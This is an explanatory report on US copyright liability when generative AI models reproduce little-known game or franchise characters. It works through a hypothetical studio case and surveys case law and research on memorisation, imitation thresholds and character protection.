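# Copyright liability when generative AI reproduces little-known franchise material

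## The situation and the copyright rules that govern it

Generative AI models produce text, images, video or sound in response to a written prompt. They are trained on very large collections of existing material, much of it under copyright, and their output sometimes closely resembles one particular work in the collection. The person who typed the prompt will usually notice a copy of a famous film character, but a picture copied from a franchise they have never heard of can end up in a product and on sale before anybody objects. Copyright law then determines whether liability for the copy falls on the person who used it or on one or more of the companies that built, ran or distributed the model.

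### An invented case

The following case is hypothetical. Two partners run a small game studio and need a guardian character for a forest level. They subscribe to an online image service and ask for a full-body image of an antlered forest guardian in a mossy cloak, in the style of game concept art. The prompt names no game, character or artist. One result shows a tall figure with a mask of cracked bark, a lantern hanging from its left antler and a row of small brass keys holding its cloak shut. The partners did not ask for these three details, but they like them. They clean up the picture, build an animated figure from it, put the figure on the game's store page and release the game, which sells about 4,000 copies in four months.

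The partners then receive a letter from the copyright owner of a series of adventure games that ran from 1993 to 1998 and that nobody has sold since. Neither partner had heard of the series. The forest guardian in those games wears a bark mask, carries a lantern on its left antler and fastens its cloak with brass keys. A fan had noticed the likeness and posted side-by-side screenshots.

Besides the two partners, several companies had a hand in this, and they did quite different things.

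| Party | What it did | What it knew before the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Rightsholder (owner of the old series) | Bought the copyrights when the original publisher closed; sells nothing from the series today | Knew its own character; learned of the new game from the fan's post |
| Developer (trained the model) | Trained the model on images from the web, among them screenshots from fan sites about old games; released the finished model for download | Knew that the training images included copyrighted ones; never looked for this series |
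| Hosting platform (stores models) | Offers the developer's model for download, next to models and images from its other users | Knew the developer's description of the model |
| Operator (runs the image service) | Downloaded the model, runs it for paying subscribers and returned the picture | Had the prompt and the picture in its logs; no employee looked at either |
| User (the game studio) | Wrote the prompt, picked the result, reworked it and shipped it | Knew that a model had made the picture; did not know the old series |
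| Game store | Shows the game's page and sells the copies | Knew that the game contained AI-generated art; knew nothing of the likeness |

Real chains are often shorter. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on their own cloud services, so each is both developer and operator. Meta, Microsoft and Google have also released models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, retrain and run. People downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in one month. A developer that releases weights gives up most of its control over what others do with them and may never see the prompts.

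The store's knowledge in the table also has a real-world parallel. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, has begun to enforce disclosure of AI use in games. Geigner (2026) defended this policy against the head of a rival company in *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn't 'Irresponsible' For Having An AI Disclosure Tag*. The store can learn from such a disclosure how a studio made its art, but not whether the art resembles somebody else's.

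### The rules

The rules below are from United States law. Section 106 of the Copyright Act, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, prepare derivative works (adaptations), distribute copies to the public, and perform or display the work publicly. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, an owner claiming infringement must show that it holds a valid copyright and that someone copied original elements of the work. Even a version with significant changes infringes if it is "substantially similar" to the original in what copyright protects.

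Discontinuing a series does not end its copyright. If the old publisher's employees made the first game and the publisher released it in 1993, US copyright in that game lasts until the end of 2088.

The invented case involves nearly all of these rights. Generating the picture made a copy if the likeness is close enough, though lawyers dispute whether the studio or the operator made it. The studio then made further copies while it worked, adapted the character by animating it, displayed it on the store page and distributed it with each sale. The store took part in the display and distribution. Some lawyers doubt that generating the picture matters much on its own. Randall McCarthy, an attorney quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), argued that a user may still change what the machine returned, and that nobody infringes until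 the work is finished. That argument could help a user who does nothing more with the picture, but it does little for a studio that has sold 4,000 copies.

Copyright protects expression, not ideas. A federal court in California repeated this in 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors against the company that makes the Claude models. Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) summarizes the ruling as stressing that copyright does not cover the methods, concepts or principles embodied in a work. So the owner of the old series has no claim to antlered forest guardians, which are far older than video games, and probably none to mossy cloaks. Its claim has to rest on the particular way its artists drew and equipped this guardian, with the mask, the lantern and the keys together, none of which the studio asked for.

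Copyright infringement requires neither intent nor knowledge, and this is the rule that matters most to the two partners. They may be liable even though they had never seen the old games. IP in Brief's *Primer on Direct and Secondary Liability in Copyright Litigation* quotes federal appeals court decisions from 2004 and 2016 on this point. The 2016 decision called infringement a "strict liability offense" because a plaintiff need not prove unlawful intent. Ignorance can reduce what an infringer pays, in some cases to $200 per work according to the Copyright Alliance's *Innocent Infringer Defense*, but it does not remove liability. Infringement does require copying, so an artist who created the same figure independently, with no direct or indirect contact with the old guardian, would not infringe.

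Copyright law was once more lenient toward people who copied without knowing it. The law professor Reese, in *Innocent Infringement in U.S. Copyright Law*, dates the present rule to a 1931 Supreme Court decision. In the early republic, authors got no protection unless they registered a work, printed a copyright notice and deposited a copy, and most did not bother. Surviving records from seven states for 1790 to 1800 list fewer than 800 registered works, while historians know of more than 15,000 American publications from the same years. Reese estimates that perhaps five percent were protected. A printer could check a work for a notice and, if there was none, would generally be right to assume that the work was free to use. Until 1909, sellers of infringing copies were liable only if they knew that the copies infringed.

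Under that older rule for sellers, the game store in the invented case would have had a complete defense against the rightsholder. The studio's position is less clear. According to Reese, nearly all of the original safeguards had eroded by 1989, so a game series from the 1990s falls entirely under the modern regime and needed no notice to gain protection. But a notice would have done little to help the partners. Under the old system, a copier was assumed to have the original and be able to read the notice on its first page, whereas an image model returns the figure without the box, the title screen or the name.

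The rules so far concern direct liability, the responsibility of whoever commits the infringing act. Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's infringement, and it can be vicarious or contributory. The Supreme Court restated the rules for both in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony* (opinion on FindLaw), a case about an internet provider whose subscribers shared music illegally. Vicarious liability falls on a party that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Contributory liability falls on a service provider that intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement (inducement) or offered a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use; showing that the provider knew some customers infringed is not enough.

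Combined with the rule on innocent infringement, this distributes liability oddly. The studio can be liable without any fault, even though it had no way of recognising the old character. The companies that chose the training data or run the service are liable for the studio's act only if the owner can show intent, or profit combined with control. If a court finds that they made or distributed the copy, however, they can be direct infringers themselves, and the owner would not have to show either.

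Fair use is a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying, and the defendant has to prove it. Courts weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market.

### Training and outputs

Two different acts of copying can lead to a lawsuit here. The developer copied screenshots of the old games when it assembled its training data, and months or years later the service produced a new picture of the guardian. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, updated in November 2026, treats training a generative program and using one as separate infringement questions. Fair use doctrine more or less requires this, since courts assess each use of a work separately because the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

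*Bartz* is the clearest example of a developer winning on the first question without the court deciding the second. The court held that training language models on books was fair use, but refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) records that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text, and that the court noted Anthropic ran software to block such text. Ropes & Gray regard the absence of infringing outputs as central to the result. A developer whose model returns a recognisable guardian with brass keys on its cloak could therefore not simply rely on *Bartz*, even to defend its training.

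The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way in September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw service. The engine answered questions only with passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. The court still held that using the headnotes was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was because ROSS aspired to compete directly with the company whose material it had used. This was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The ruling leaves much unsettled for image models, because the ROSS engine generated no new expression. But it shows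 that a company can lose a case over its training even when nobody complains about its outputs.

An output can infringe even if the training was lawful. The court in *Bartz* compared a model in training to a reader who absorbs many books in the hope of becoming a writer. That comparison favours the developer on training, but it doesn't extend to every output. A person may study a library's comics for years without infringing, but will infringe by drawing one of the characters from memory and selling the drawing, which is a new copy with its own purpose. In the invented case, the output serves the same purpose as the original, since both are characters for players to meet in a game, and it lacks whatever made the training transformative. The law firm Shumaker, in its alert *AI Copyright Showdown*, expects the distinction between training and output to become one of the defining principles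 in this field. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote that outputs which closely resemble protected characters "likely infringe" the reproduction right, and left the question of who is liable for them to a later part of its study.

The model itself may hold a third copy. If training leaves a work recoverable from the weights, the U.S. Copyright Office sees a strong argument that copying the weights copies the work, even when the person copying them had no part in the training. Courts have reached different results. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge called the idea that a language model was itself an infringing adaptation "nonsensical", but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the model could return anything close to their books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, another judge allowed a claim to proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished image model. The Office reconciles the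 two by asking whether the model in question has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question. This test is difficult for the hosting platform and the operator in the invented case, because the answer may differ for every work in the training data and neither of them trained the model.

### Little-known works

In this report, a work is little-known if it is under copyright and the person using the model would not recognise it, regardless of how often it appeared in the training data. For example, a game series that sold modestly in the 1990s may have left thousands of screenshots, scans and fan drawings on the web, so a model may have been trained on many images of characters that most people under forty have never seen. A comic that every teenager in one country knows can also be little-known to a user in another.

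Copyright law doesn't distinguish between famous and little-known works, so the owner of a forgotten game has the same exclusive rights as Disney. But most of the litigation over generated characters so far comes from owners of famous ones. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have sued the image service Midjourney and the Chinese company MiniMax. The Midjourney case, which involves Darth Vader, Mickey Mouse, Shrek and Bart Simpson among other characters, was still pending when Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported on it in August 2026. A user who receives a picture of Darth Vader can hardly claim not to have recognised him, and nor can the company that sold the subscription. Almost nothing the parties argue in such a case depends on whether anyone could have recognised the character, which is the first point the two partners would want to raise in court.

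## How a model reproduces a character the user never named

Barring a remarkable coincidence, the bark mask, lantern and brass keys in the hypothetical case came from the model's training images. To prove copying, a rightsholder has to explain how the model could reproduce them without anyone typing the character's name.

### From captioned images to a new picture

Most models that researchers have tested for copying are diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. Developers train them on images and the text that accompanies those images on the web. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, were trained on images from LAION, a collection whose English part alone holds 2.3 billion image-caption pairs.

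Training repeats one exercise over and over. The software takes an image, mixes random noise into it and has the model predict the noise. Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the noisy image as

x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where x is the clean image, ε is the noise, and aₜ shrinks as the step number t rises, so that at the highest steps almost nothing of the image remains. The software then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between ε and the model's prediction. A model that can predict the noise can also recover the image, because subtracting the noise leaves the picture underneath.

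A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption into a list of numbers that helps the model predict what lies under the noise. When noise hides half of a figure, the word "plumber" makes some completions more likely than others. Over many examples, the weights come to link words with the visual features that usually accompany them. The model links video game plumbers with red caps because the images with such captions show red caps, not because a programmer entered that rule.

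To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and gives the model the user's prompt in place of a caption. The model predicts the noise, the software removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, often several dozen times. Starting from different random noise produces a different picture.

How much the output varies between random starts depends on the training images that match the prompt. Images captioned "knight" show thousands of armour designs, so the random start largely decides which one appears. Images captioned with both "video game" and "plumber" mostly show Nintendo's Mario, so his cap, moustache and overalls are the best guess at every step, and nearly every random start leads to him. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang et al., 2024) reports that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

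A model can reproduce a feature that every training example shares, whatever the prompt. VideoCrafter2, a video model, learned only from watermarked stock clips. *VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for video models, prompted it for a butterfly, and the letters "sh" from "shutterstock" were still visible in the result.

By the same logic, a model can reproduce a little-known design if that design dominates the images that match the prompt. A few hundred screenshots of the old forest guardian are a negligible fraction of a collection of billions, but they could be a large share of the images that show an antlered video game guardian in a mossy cloak. The model would then add the mask, lantern and keys because they appear with the antlers and cloak in most of those images. This is an inference from how the models work, and the experiments described below did not test it on works this obscure.

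Some models learn from collections that tie names to looks much more tightly than web captions do. Danbooru is a public archive of anime-style art whose volunteers tag each picture with its characters, artist and visible features. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on this archive. Developers commonly drop some tags at random during training so that a model does not depend on any one of them. Park and colleagues sometimes exempted certain character and artist names from this step, and the model learned characters faster and mixed up their features less. They also report that the model sometimes generated specific characters "inductively", which they had expected and describe as a weak leakage of the dataset.

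A developer cannot rule out the problem by training only on licensed pictures. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports on CommonCanvas, a model trained entirely on photographs under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The model still generated recognisable images of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man when prompted with their names. Photographs of toys or people in costume might explain this, since a photographer can license a photograph without owning the design of the toy or costume.

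### Copying one image and redrawing a character

A model can produce a near-copy of one training image, which researchers call memorisation, or it can draw a known character in a pose and scene that no training image contains. Most early research dealt with memorisation.

In the best-known experiment, Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, used their captions as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different random starts should give different pictures, so they looked for prompts where at least ten of the 500 were almost identical, then compared those pictures with the training images. They found 94 copies using a strict measure of pixel distance, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109, about one in 3,200 of the images most likely to be copied. Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of the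 1,000 most duplicated images that they tried.

Duplicates matter because the model trains a hundred times as often on an image that appears a hundred times in the collection, usually with similar captions. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, though they had specifically looked for duplicated images. When they tried unusual images without duplicates, Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 and Imagen reproduced three of 500. So a rare picture is fairly safe from this kind of copying, but less so in a model that has more capacity and trains longer on a smaller collection.

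According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation, but some memorisation remains. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from several later systems, including Midjourney version 4. Some systems that had removed duplicates still returned what Webster calls template verbatims, in which most of a training image comes back intact. These are harder to find because a tester has to mask part of the picture to see the match.

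The forest guardian probably isn't a case of memorisation in this sense. Carlini and colleagues did not count Stable Diffusion's recognisable photograph of Barack Obama as memorised, because it was not close to any single training image. A model can reproduce a character in the same way, by combining what many pictures of it have in common and drawing it from a new angle. Removing duplicates from the training data does little to prevent this, because 500 different fan drawings of one guardian are not duplicates. A search for near-identical training images may also find nothing, even though the generated picture includes the guardian's mask, lantern and keys. Such a picture can fail the pixel measure and still be substantially similar in the legal sense.

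### Prompts that leave out the name

He et al. were among the first to measure how often a description or a few keywords produce a specific character without naming it, which they call indirect anchoring. They tested 50 characters from films, animation and video games, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Monkey D. Luffy, on five image models and one video model. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, judged whether each picture showed the intended character and was right about 82 percent of the time.

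The main results come from an open model called Playground v2.5. Leaving out a character's name made surprisingly little difference, as the model produced about 60 percent of the characters when the prompt named them and about 48 percent when it instead described them in about 60 words.

They then compared three ways of finding the keywords that trigger a character most reliably. The first took the words that a language model listed first, and the second took those whose numerical representations in the text encoder were closest to that of the character's name. The third counted how often each word appeared together with the name in a body of text. Counting in LAION's captions worked best for most selections. Five of these keywords did almost as well as the 60-word description, and twenty did better. This is good evidence for the account above, because how well a word triggered a character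 depended on how often the two had appeared together in the kind of captions that image models learn from.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested only six characters, all from the highest-grossing media franchises, and had human judges assess the results. Nearly every picture matched when the prompt named the character. When the prompt gave a description instead, the rate varied widely by model and character. Stable Diffusion XL produced Superman in 94 percent of its attempts and Super Mario in 10 percent, while Midjourney produced each of the six in at least 86 percent. Stable Video Diffusion, which makes short clips, ranged from 46 to 90 percent. The five judges confirmed beforehand that they knew the characters, but it would be hard to find judges who know the characters of a little-known game.

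These models are now old. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run in March 2026, of fourteen image models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana. The test covered 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Prompts that named the subject produced recognisable protected material about half the time, and prompts that didn't name it did so 27 to 28 percent of the time. For unnamed video game characters, the average was also 27 to 28 percent, but it was 9 to 16 percent on Amazon's Nova Canvas, depending on the type of prompt, and 40 to 51 percent on Imagen 4. The problem remained after two years of development, even though all the commercial services in the test had filters.

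He and colleagues studied 50 popular characters and left less popular ones to future work. Hoag and colleagues compared more and less mainstream subjects, and found recognisable results 1.7 times as often for the more mainstream. This is only limited evidence that little-known works are reproduced less often, for two reasons. First, a fairly small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, supplied the names for the "less mainstream" list, so the list contains only what that model could recall. Its examples include Aloy, the heroine of a series that has sold in the millions. Second, a different model judged the pictures without being told which subject to look for, so it could flag only what it recognised. It would probably have passed the forest guardian as an original design. Hoag and colleagues concede that the gap may be overestimated for this reason. Their judge was also right on only about 68 percent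 of the pictures in a separate check, and tended to see protected material where there was none, so all of these rates are rough.

The prompts also differ from those of an unsuspecting user. In all three studies, a language model wrote the descriptions with a particular character in mind and included as many of its features as would fit. The partners described their own idea and happened to come near an existing design. The odds of that happening for any one character are surely much lower than 28 percent, but the partners would be in trouble if the picture matched any of the many protected characters. None of the three studies estimated this overall risk. They also did not test settings, props or 3D models, which make up much of what a game studio would generate. The same mechanism should apply to a castle or a sword that dominates the images matching a prompt, but the studies measured rates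 only for characters, faces and logos.

### How many training images it takes

A model can't reproduce a design that hardly appears in its training data. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to find the "imitation threshold", the number of images at which imitation begins. Ideally, they would have trained one model after another, adding pictures of the same subject until it became recognisable, but that would have cost millions of dollars. Instead, they used existing models and compared many subjects that appear in the training data at different frequencies.

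The researchers collected four sets of 400 subjects each: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles, and modern art styles. For every subject, they searched the LAION captions for the name and used a recognition program to discard images that did not show the subject. On average, only 60 percent of the images with the right name in the caption showed the subject. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each subject and scored their similarity to the training images. They sorted the subjects by number of training images and used a statistical procedure to find the first point where the scores jumped.

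| Training images at the threshold | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise this as 200 to 600 images and conclude that models cannot imitate a subject that appears fewer than 200 times. That conclusion is too strong, because three of their eight figures are below 200. The final version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), covers four models and three training sets and gives a range of 200 to 700. The threshold matched human judgment fairly well. When fifteen people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their view of which ones were recognisable agreed with the threshold in 82.5 percent of cases.

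Two exceptions matter when applying these numbers to game characters. The actress Thandiwe Newton appeared in only 172 images under that name, yet the model imitated her well. Another 12,177 images had captions that spelled her first name "Thandie". A character from an old game may likewise have a Japanese name, an English name and a fan nickname, and a rightsholder who counts only one of them will underestimate how much material the model had to learn from. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 images, well above the threshold, but the model imitated her badly. She was alone in only six of them, and Verma and colleagues suspect that other people in a picture make it harder to connect a name with the right face.

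If models learn characters at all as they learn faces and styles, the little-known works most at risk are those with a small but devoted following. Their fan wikis, scans and fan art can easily add up to several hundred images of one character. Portraits and fan art usually show the character alone, so they should be more useful for training than crowded screenshots. A few dozen enthusiasts may have supplied the whole collection, but the model learns just as much from it. For anime and game art, the Danbooru archive is another source of such pictures. *AnimeAdapter* (2026), a paper on a tool for drawing consistent characters, puts the 2025 edition of the archive at about 9.1 million entries. Its researchers kept about 4.5 million, those with a single character and no explicit content.

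A merchant who appears in one scene of an old game and in nine screenshots on the web is probably too rare for a general model to reproduce from a prompt. The same is probably true of most material in an unpublished portfolio or a game that nobody wrote about. The main exception is a single picture with many copies, such as a box cover on hundreds of shop pages, because the model may memorise it.

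Neither 200 nor 700 images is a reliably safe limit. Verma and colleagues did not test fictional characters, whose fixed costumes might be easier or harder to learn than a face. They also assumed that every image of a subject contributes equally, which they admit is not quite true. All their prompts named the subject, and a model that can draw the guardian when given its name may not draw it from a description, especially if many other designs fit the same words. Enough training images therefore make an accidental match possible, but not necessarily likely.

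### LoRA files and reference images

A model can still reproduce a character far below the threshold if somebody adds the character after the main training. People usually do this with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that changes what a finished model draws.

Each layer of a model contains a large table of weights, W. A LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the LoRA needs only 16,000. Because training changes only these, it takes little computing power and very few images. *Interactive Drawing Guidance for Anime Illustrations with Diffusion Model* (2025) describes teaching Stable Diffusion an anime style with 40 pictures, 17 of them from the art site Pixiv. The imitation threshold does not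 apply to such cases, which Verma and colleagues explicitly separate from the question they study.

A fan of the old game series could therefore make a LoRA of the forest guardian from a few dozen screenshots and upload it to a hosting platform. The character's name on the file would give downloaders some warning, but if the fan calls it "mossy woodland spirits", a studio could use it without learning where the design came from. Such files may also retain their training images. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a method for recovering these images from fine-tuned models that people have shared online, which could help a rightsholder prove which pictures the maker of a file used. Chinese courts have decided disputes over LoRA files of protected characters.

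A user can also supply the design by uploading a picture and asking for something like it. Many services accept a reference image along with the prompt, and the tool in *AnimeAdapter* is designed to carry a character's appearance from one picture into new ones. Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026), in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, distinguish this route from memorisation and consider it relatively underexplored, although video producers routinely animate still images. They took 250 pictures of 50 copyrighted characters and other subjects, had one model redraw each picture and another turn the result into a short video. A program that compared the videos with the original pictures linked 138 of 139 test videos to protected material. The test was fairly easy, since the videos without protected material showed quite different, invented subjects, but it indicates that a character's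 face, costume and colours largely survive both steps.

A user who uploads a picture of Darth Vader knows what it shows, but a studio may not recognize the antlered figure in an uncredited drawing from an image-sharing site, or in a sketch that a freelancer traced. If it uploads either one, the number of training images is irrelevant, because the figure's mask and keys are already in the file. The studio can run an image search on that file before generating anything. With a text prompt, it has only the output to search.

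## What a rightsholder must prove when the work is little known

To win a lawsuit, the owner of the old adventure games must show that copyright protects what the studio used, that the likeness came from copying rather than chance, and that the two figures share enough protected expression. A fan's side-by-side screenshots are not enough to prove all three. Owners of famous characters can usually prove protection and copying easily, but the owner of a forgotten series may fail on either. However, copying can be easier to prove against the user of an AI model than against a human artist.

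### Owning the work and protecting the character

The owner must first show that it holds a valid copyright, which can take some research when the series is old. The publisher owned what its employees drew, but a freelancer who painted the guardian for the box without signing a contract probably kept the copyright in that painting. If so, the company that later bought the publisher's rights did not acquire that copyright.

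A game's copyright covers the pictures in it, but a redrawn figure may not match any one of them. The owner therefore has a stronger case if the guardian is protected as a character, separately from the games in which it appears.

Judge Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, set out the test that federal courts in the western United States use. Mark Towle built and sold replicas of Batman's car, the Batmobile, for about $90,000 each, and argued that copyright did not protect the car as it appeared in a 1966 television series and a 1989 film. The court treated the car as a character and ruled against him. Under its test, a character has protection if

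- it has physical as well as conceptual qualities;
- its makers have delineated it well enough that people can recognise it as the same character whenever it appears, with consistent, identifiable traits; and
- it is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression.

A character can qualify for copyright protection even if its appearance changes, as long as its traits persist. James Bond qualifies because he drinks martinis and has a licence to kill whichever actor plays him. The traits must also be distinctive, which rules out a magician in a black tuxedo and cape, the standard dress for stage magicians.

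The test does not require fame. Earlier decisions that Ikuta quotes had required "widely identifiable" traits, which would have made characters from a forgotten game harder to protect, but the final wording omits "widely". Fame still makes the argument easier. In the MiniMax case, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, the judge simply found that the complaint identified dozens of well-known characters that met the standard.

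Denise Daniels, an expert on children's emotional development, invented the Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each stood for one emotion. Her company presented them in a pitchbook in 2005 and a 30-minute pilot in 2007, and offered them to several media companies, including Disney. In 2015 Disney released *Inside Out*, a film about five emotions living in a girl's head. Daniels sued and lost before any court had to decide whether Disney had copied her characters.

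Judge McKeown (2020), in *Daniels v. The Walt Disney Co*, found that the Moodsters lacked a consistent identity. In the pitchbook and pilot they had thin, insect-like bodies and tall antennas, but by 2015 they were small, round bears in detectives' hats. The angry one's name changed from Roary to Rizzi to Razzy, and the personalities in the pitchbook disappeared from the later versions. The court added that a figure representing a single emotion was not especially distinctive. The Moodsters also failed an older test, which protects a character who is "the story being told", because they only served to introduce the emotions. Lowe Law reports that the court replaced this opinion with an amended one in May 2020, but Daniels still lost.

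This reasoning did not depend on how few people had heard of the Moodsters. But little-known characters are often inconsistent, because people who are still looking for a buyer tend to redesign them after failed pitches, while the owner of a hit has commercial reasons to keep the look fixed.

The forest guardian should do better than the Moodsters if it has its mask, lantern and keys in every game from 1993 to 1998. Its owner would have more trouble if the first game showed only a few dozen pixels with antlers and a brown face, the lantern was added in 1996 and the keys came last. The studio's lawyer could then argue, as Disney did, that the character was never settled. A character that appears in only one game avoids that problem, but its owner has only that game to prove that players would recognize it again.

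An owner whose character fails the test may still have a claim based on a specific work that depicts it. McKeown noted that nobody disputed the copyright in the Moodsters pitchbook and pilot themselves. The owner of the old games could likewise compare the studio's figure with a particular screenshot or box painting. This claim is narrower, because every change of pose or outfit weakens it.

### Settings and individual assets

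Settings are often harder to protect than characters. Copyright doesn't protect *scènes à faire*, the elements that almost any treatment of a subject includes, such as the mist, twisted trees, glowing mushrooms and ruined shrine of a haunted forest. It may still protect an unusual selection and arrangement of such elements, such as a shrine with a particular floor plan and a particular set of carvings. But if nearly everything in a scene is stock material, only a very close copy will infringe.

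A texture, an inventory icon or a 3D model of a lantern doesn't need a personality or a history of consistent appearances to be protected, because the US Copyright Act covers pictorial, graphic and sculptural works in their own right. In the Batmobile case, the trial court also held that the two cars qualified as sculptural works, and Ikuta left that point open only because the car's status as a character already decided the case. An owner whose character is too lightly sketched to be protected might therefore still have a good claim over a picture of an ornate key.

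The asset must show some creativity. Copyright Office regulations exclude familiar symbols and mere variations of colouring, so copyright doesn't protect the plain red heart that stands for health in many games. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a federal appeals court refused protection to detailed digital models of Toyota cars because their makers had aimed to reproduce the cars exactly and had added nothing of their own. By that reasoning, copyright probably protects a hand-painted bark texture but not an accurate 3D scan of an ordinary crate.

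### Proving that the likeness came from copying

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) illustrates independent creation by quoting the Supreme Court's example of two poets, unknown to each other, who write identical poems. Both poems are original, and copyright can protect both. The legal analysis *Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025) therefore treats the cause of a similarity as a separate element of an infringement claim.

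Because owners can rarely produce a witness to the copying, courts let them prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities suggest copying. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see the work. An owner can prove access by showing a chain of events that connects the work to the defendant, or by showing that the work circulated so widely that the defendant probably came across it.

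Both routes to proving access are difficult when a work is little known. Rodney Woodland, a freelance artist and model, sued the musician Lil Nas X over photographs on Instagram. Woodland's own posts had received between eight and 75 likes each, and he conceded that they had not circulated widely. He argued instead that the two men posted similar content, so Instagram's algorithm would have recommended his pictures to Lil Nas X. Judge Lee (2025), in *Woodland v. Hill*, rejected this as speculation. On a service with more than a billion users, the fact that both men had accounts created only a "bare possibility" that one had seen the other's work.

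Lee also reviewed older cases with similar results. A novel that had sold fewer than 1,000 copies was too obscure to prove access, and so was a home video that had sold 17,000. In another case, the court held that posting designs on the owners' public website did not amount to wide circulation. If a human freelancer had drawn the studio's guardian, the owner of the old series would have to show that the games had sold very well or that the freelancer had some connection with them.

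An owner with no evidence of access can try to prove "striking similarity", a likeness so close that independent creation is not believable. Some courts want further evidence even then. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), a musician from the Chicago area accused the Bee Gees of copying his song in "How Deep Is Your Love". He had performed his song in public two or three times and sent it to eleven music companies. An expert testified that nobody could have written the two songs independently, and the jury believed him, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the appeals court agreed.

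Arbitrary details make the best evidence of this kind. Many artists would give a forest guardian antlers, and quite a few would add a mask. But an artist has no obvious reason to hang a lantern from the left antler or fasten a cloak with a row of brass keys, so two artists are very unlikely to do both independently.

### Training data as proof of access

The use of an AI model changes how an owner can prove access. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2026 that an owner might do so by showing that the developer trained the program on the work. It would then no longer matter how many people had heard of the games. In Woodland's case, the court distinguished between a picture available online and one that the defendant had a real chance of seeing. That distinction largely disappears when the developer's software has collected pictures from millions of obscure websites that no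 individual artist would have found.

The owner still has to prove that its pictures were in the training data. Outsiders have been able to search LAION, the list of image addresses used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, but many commercial developers disclose nothing comparable. *Talkin Bout AI Generation* points out that many datasets contain no record of where each item came from, and that an owner may learn the details of training only through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. An owner that sues only the game studio would have to demand those records from a developer that is not a party to the case. The TRAIN Act, one of several bills listed by the Congressional Research Service, would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had used their works.

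Without records, the owner can still test the model by typing in the character's name. If the model draws the guardian, the developer almost certainly trained it on pictures of the guardian. If it does not, the test proves little, since the captions in the training data may have used another name or none at all.

The partners will reply that the model may have had access to the old games but that they themselves did not. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, takes this position seriously. He accepts that users may always be strictly liable, but considers this sometimes unjust when a generative model is involved. Some legal scholars go further and argue that existing decisions already require some volition or causation, which may be missing when a user copies unwittingly.

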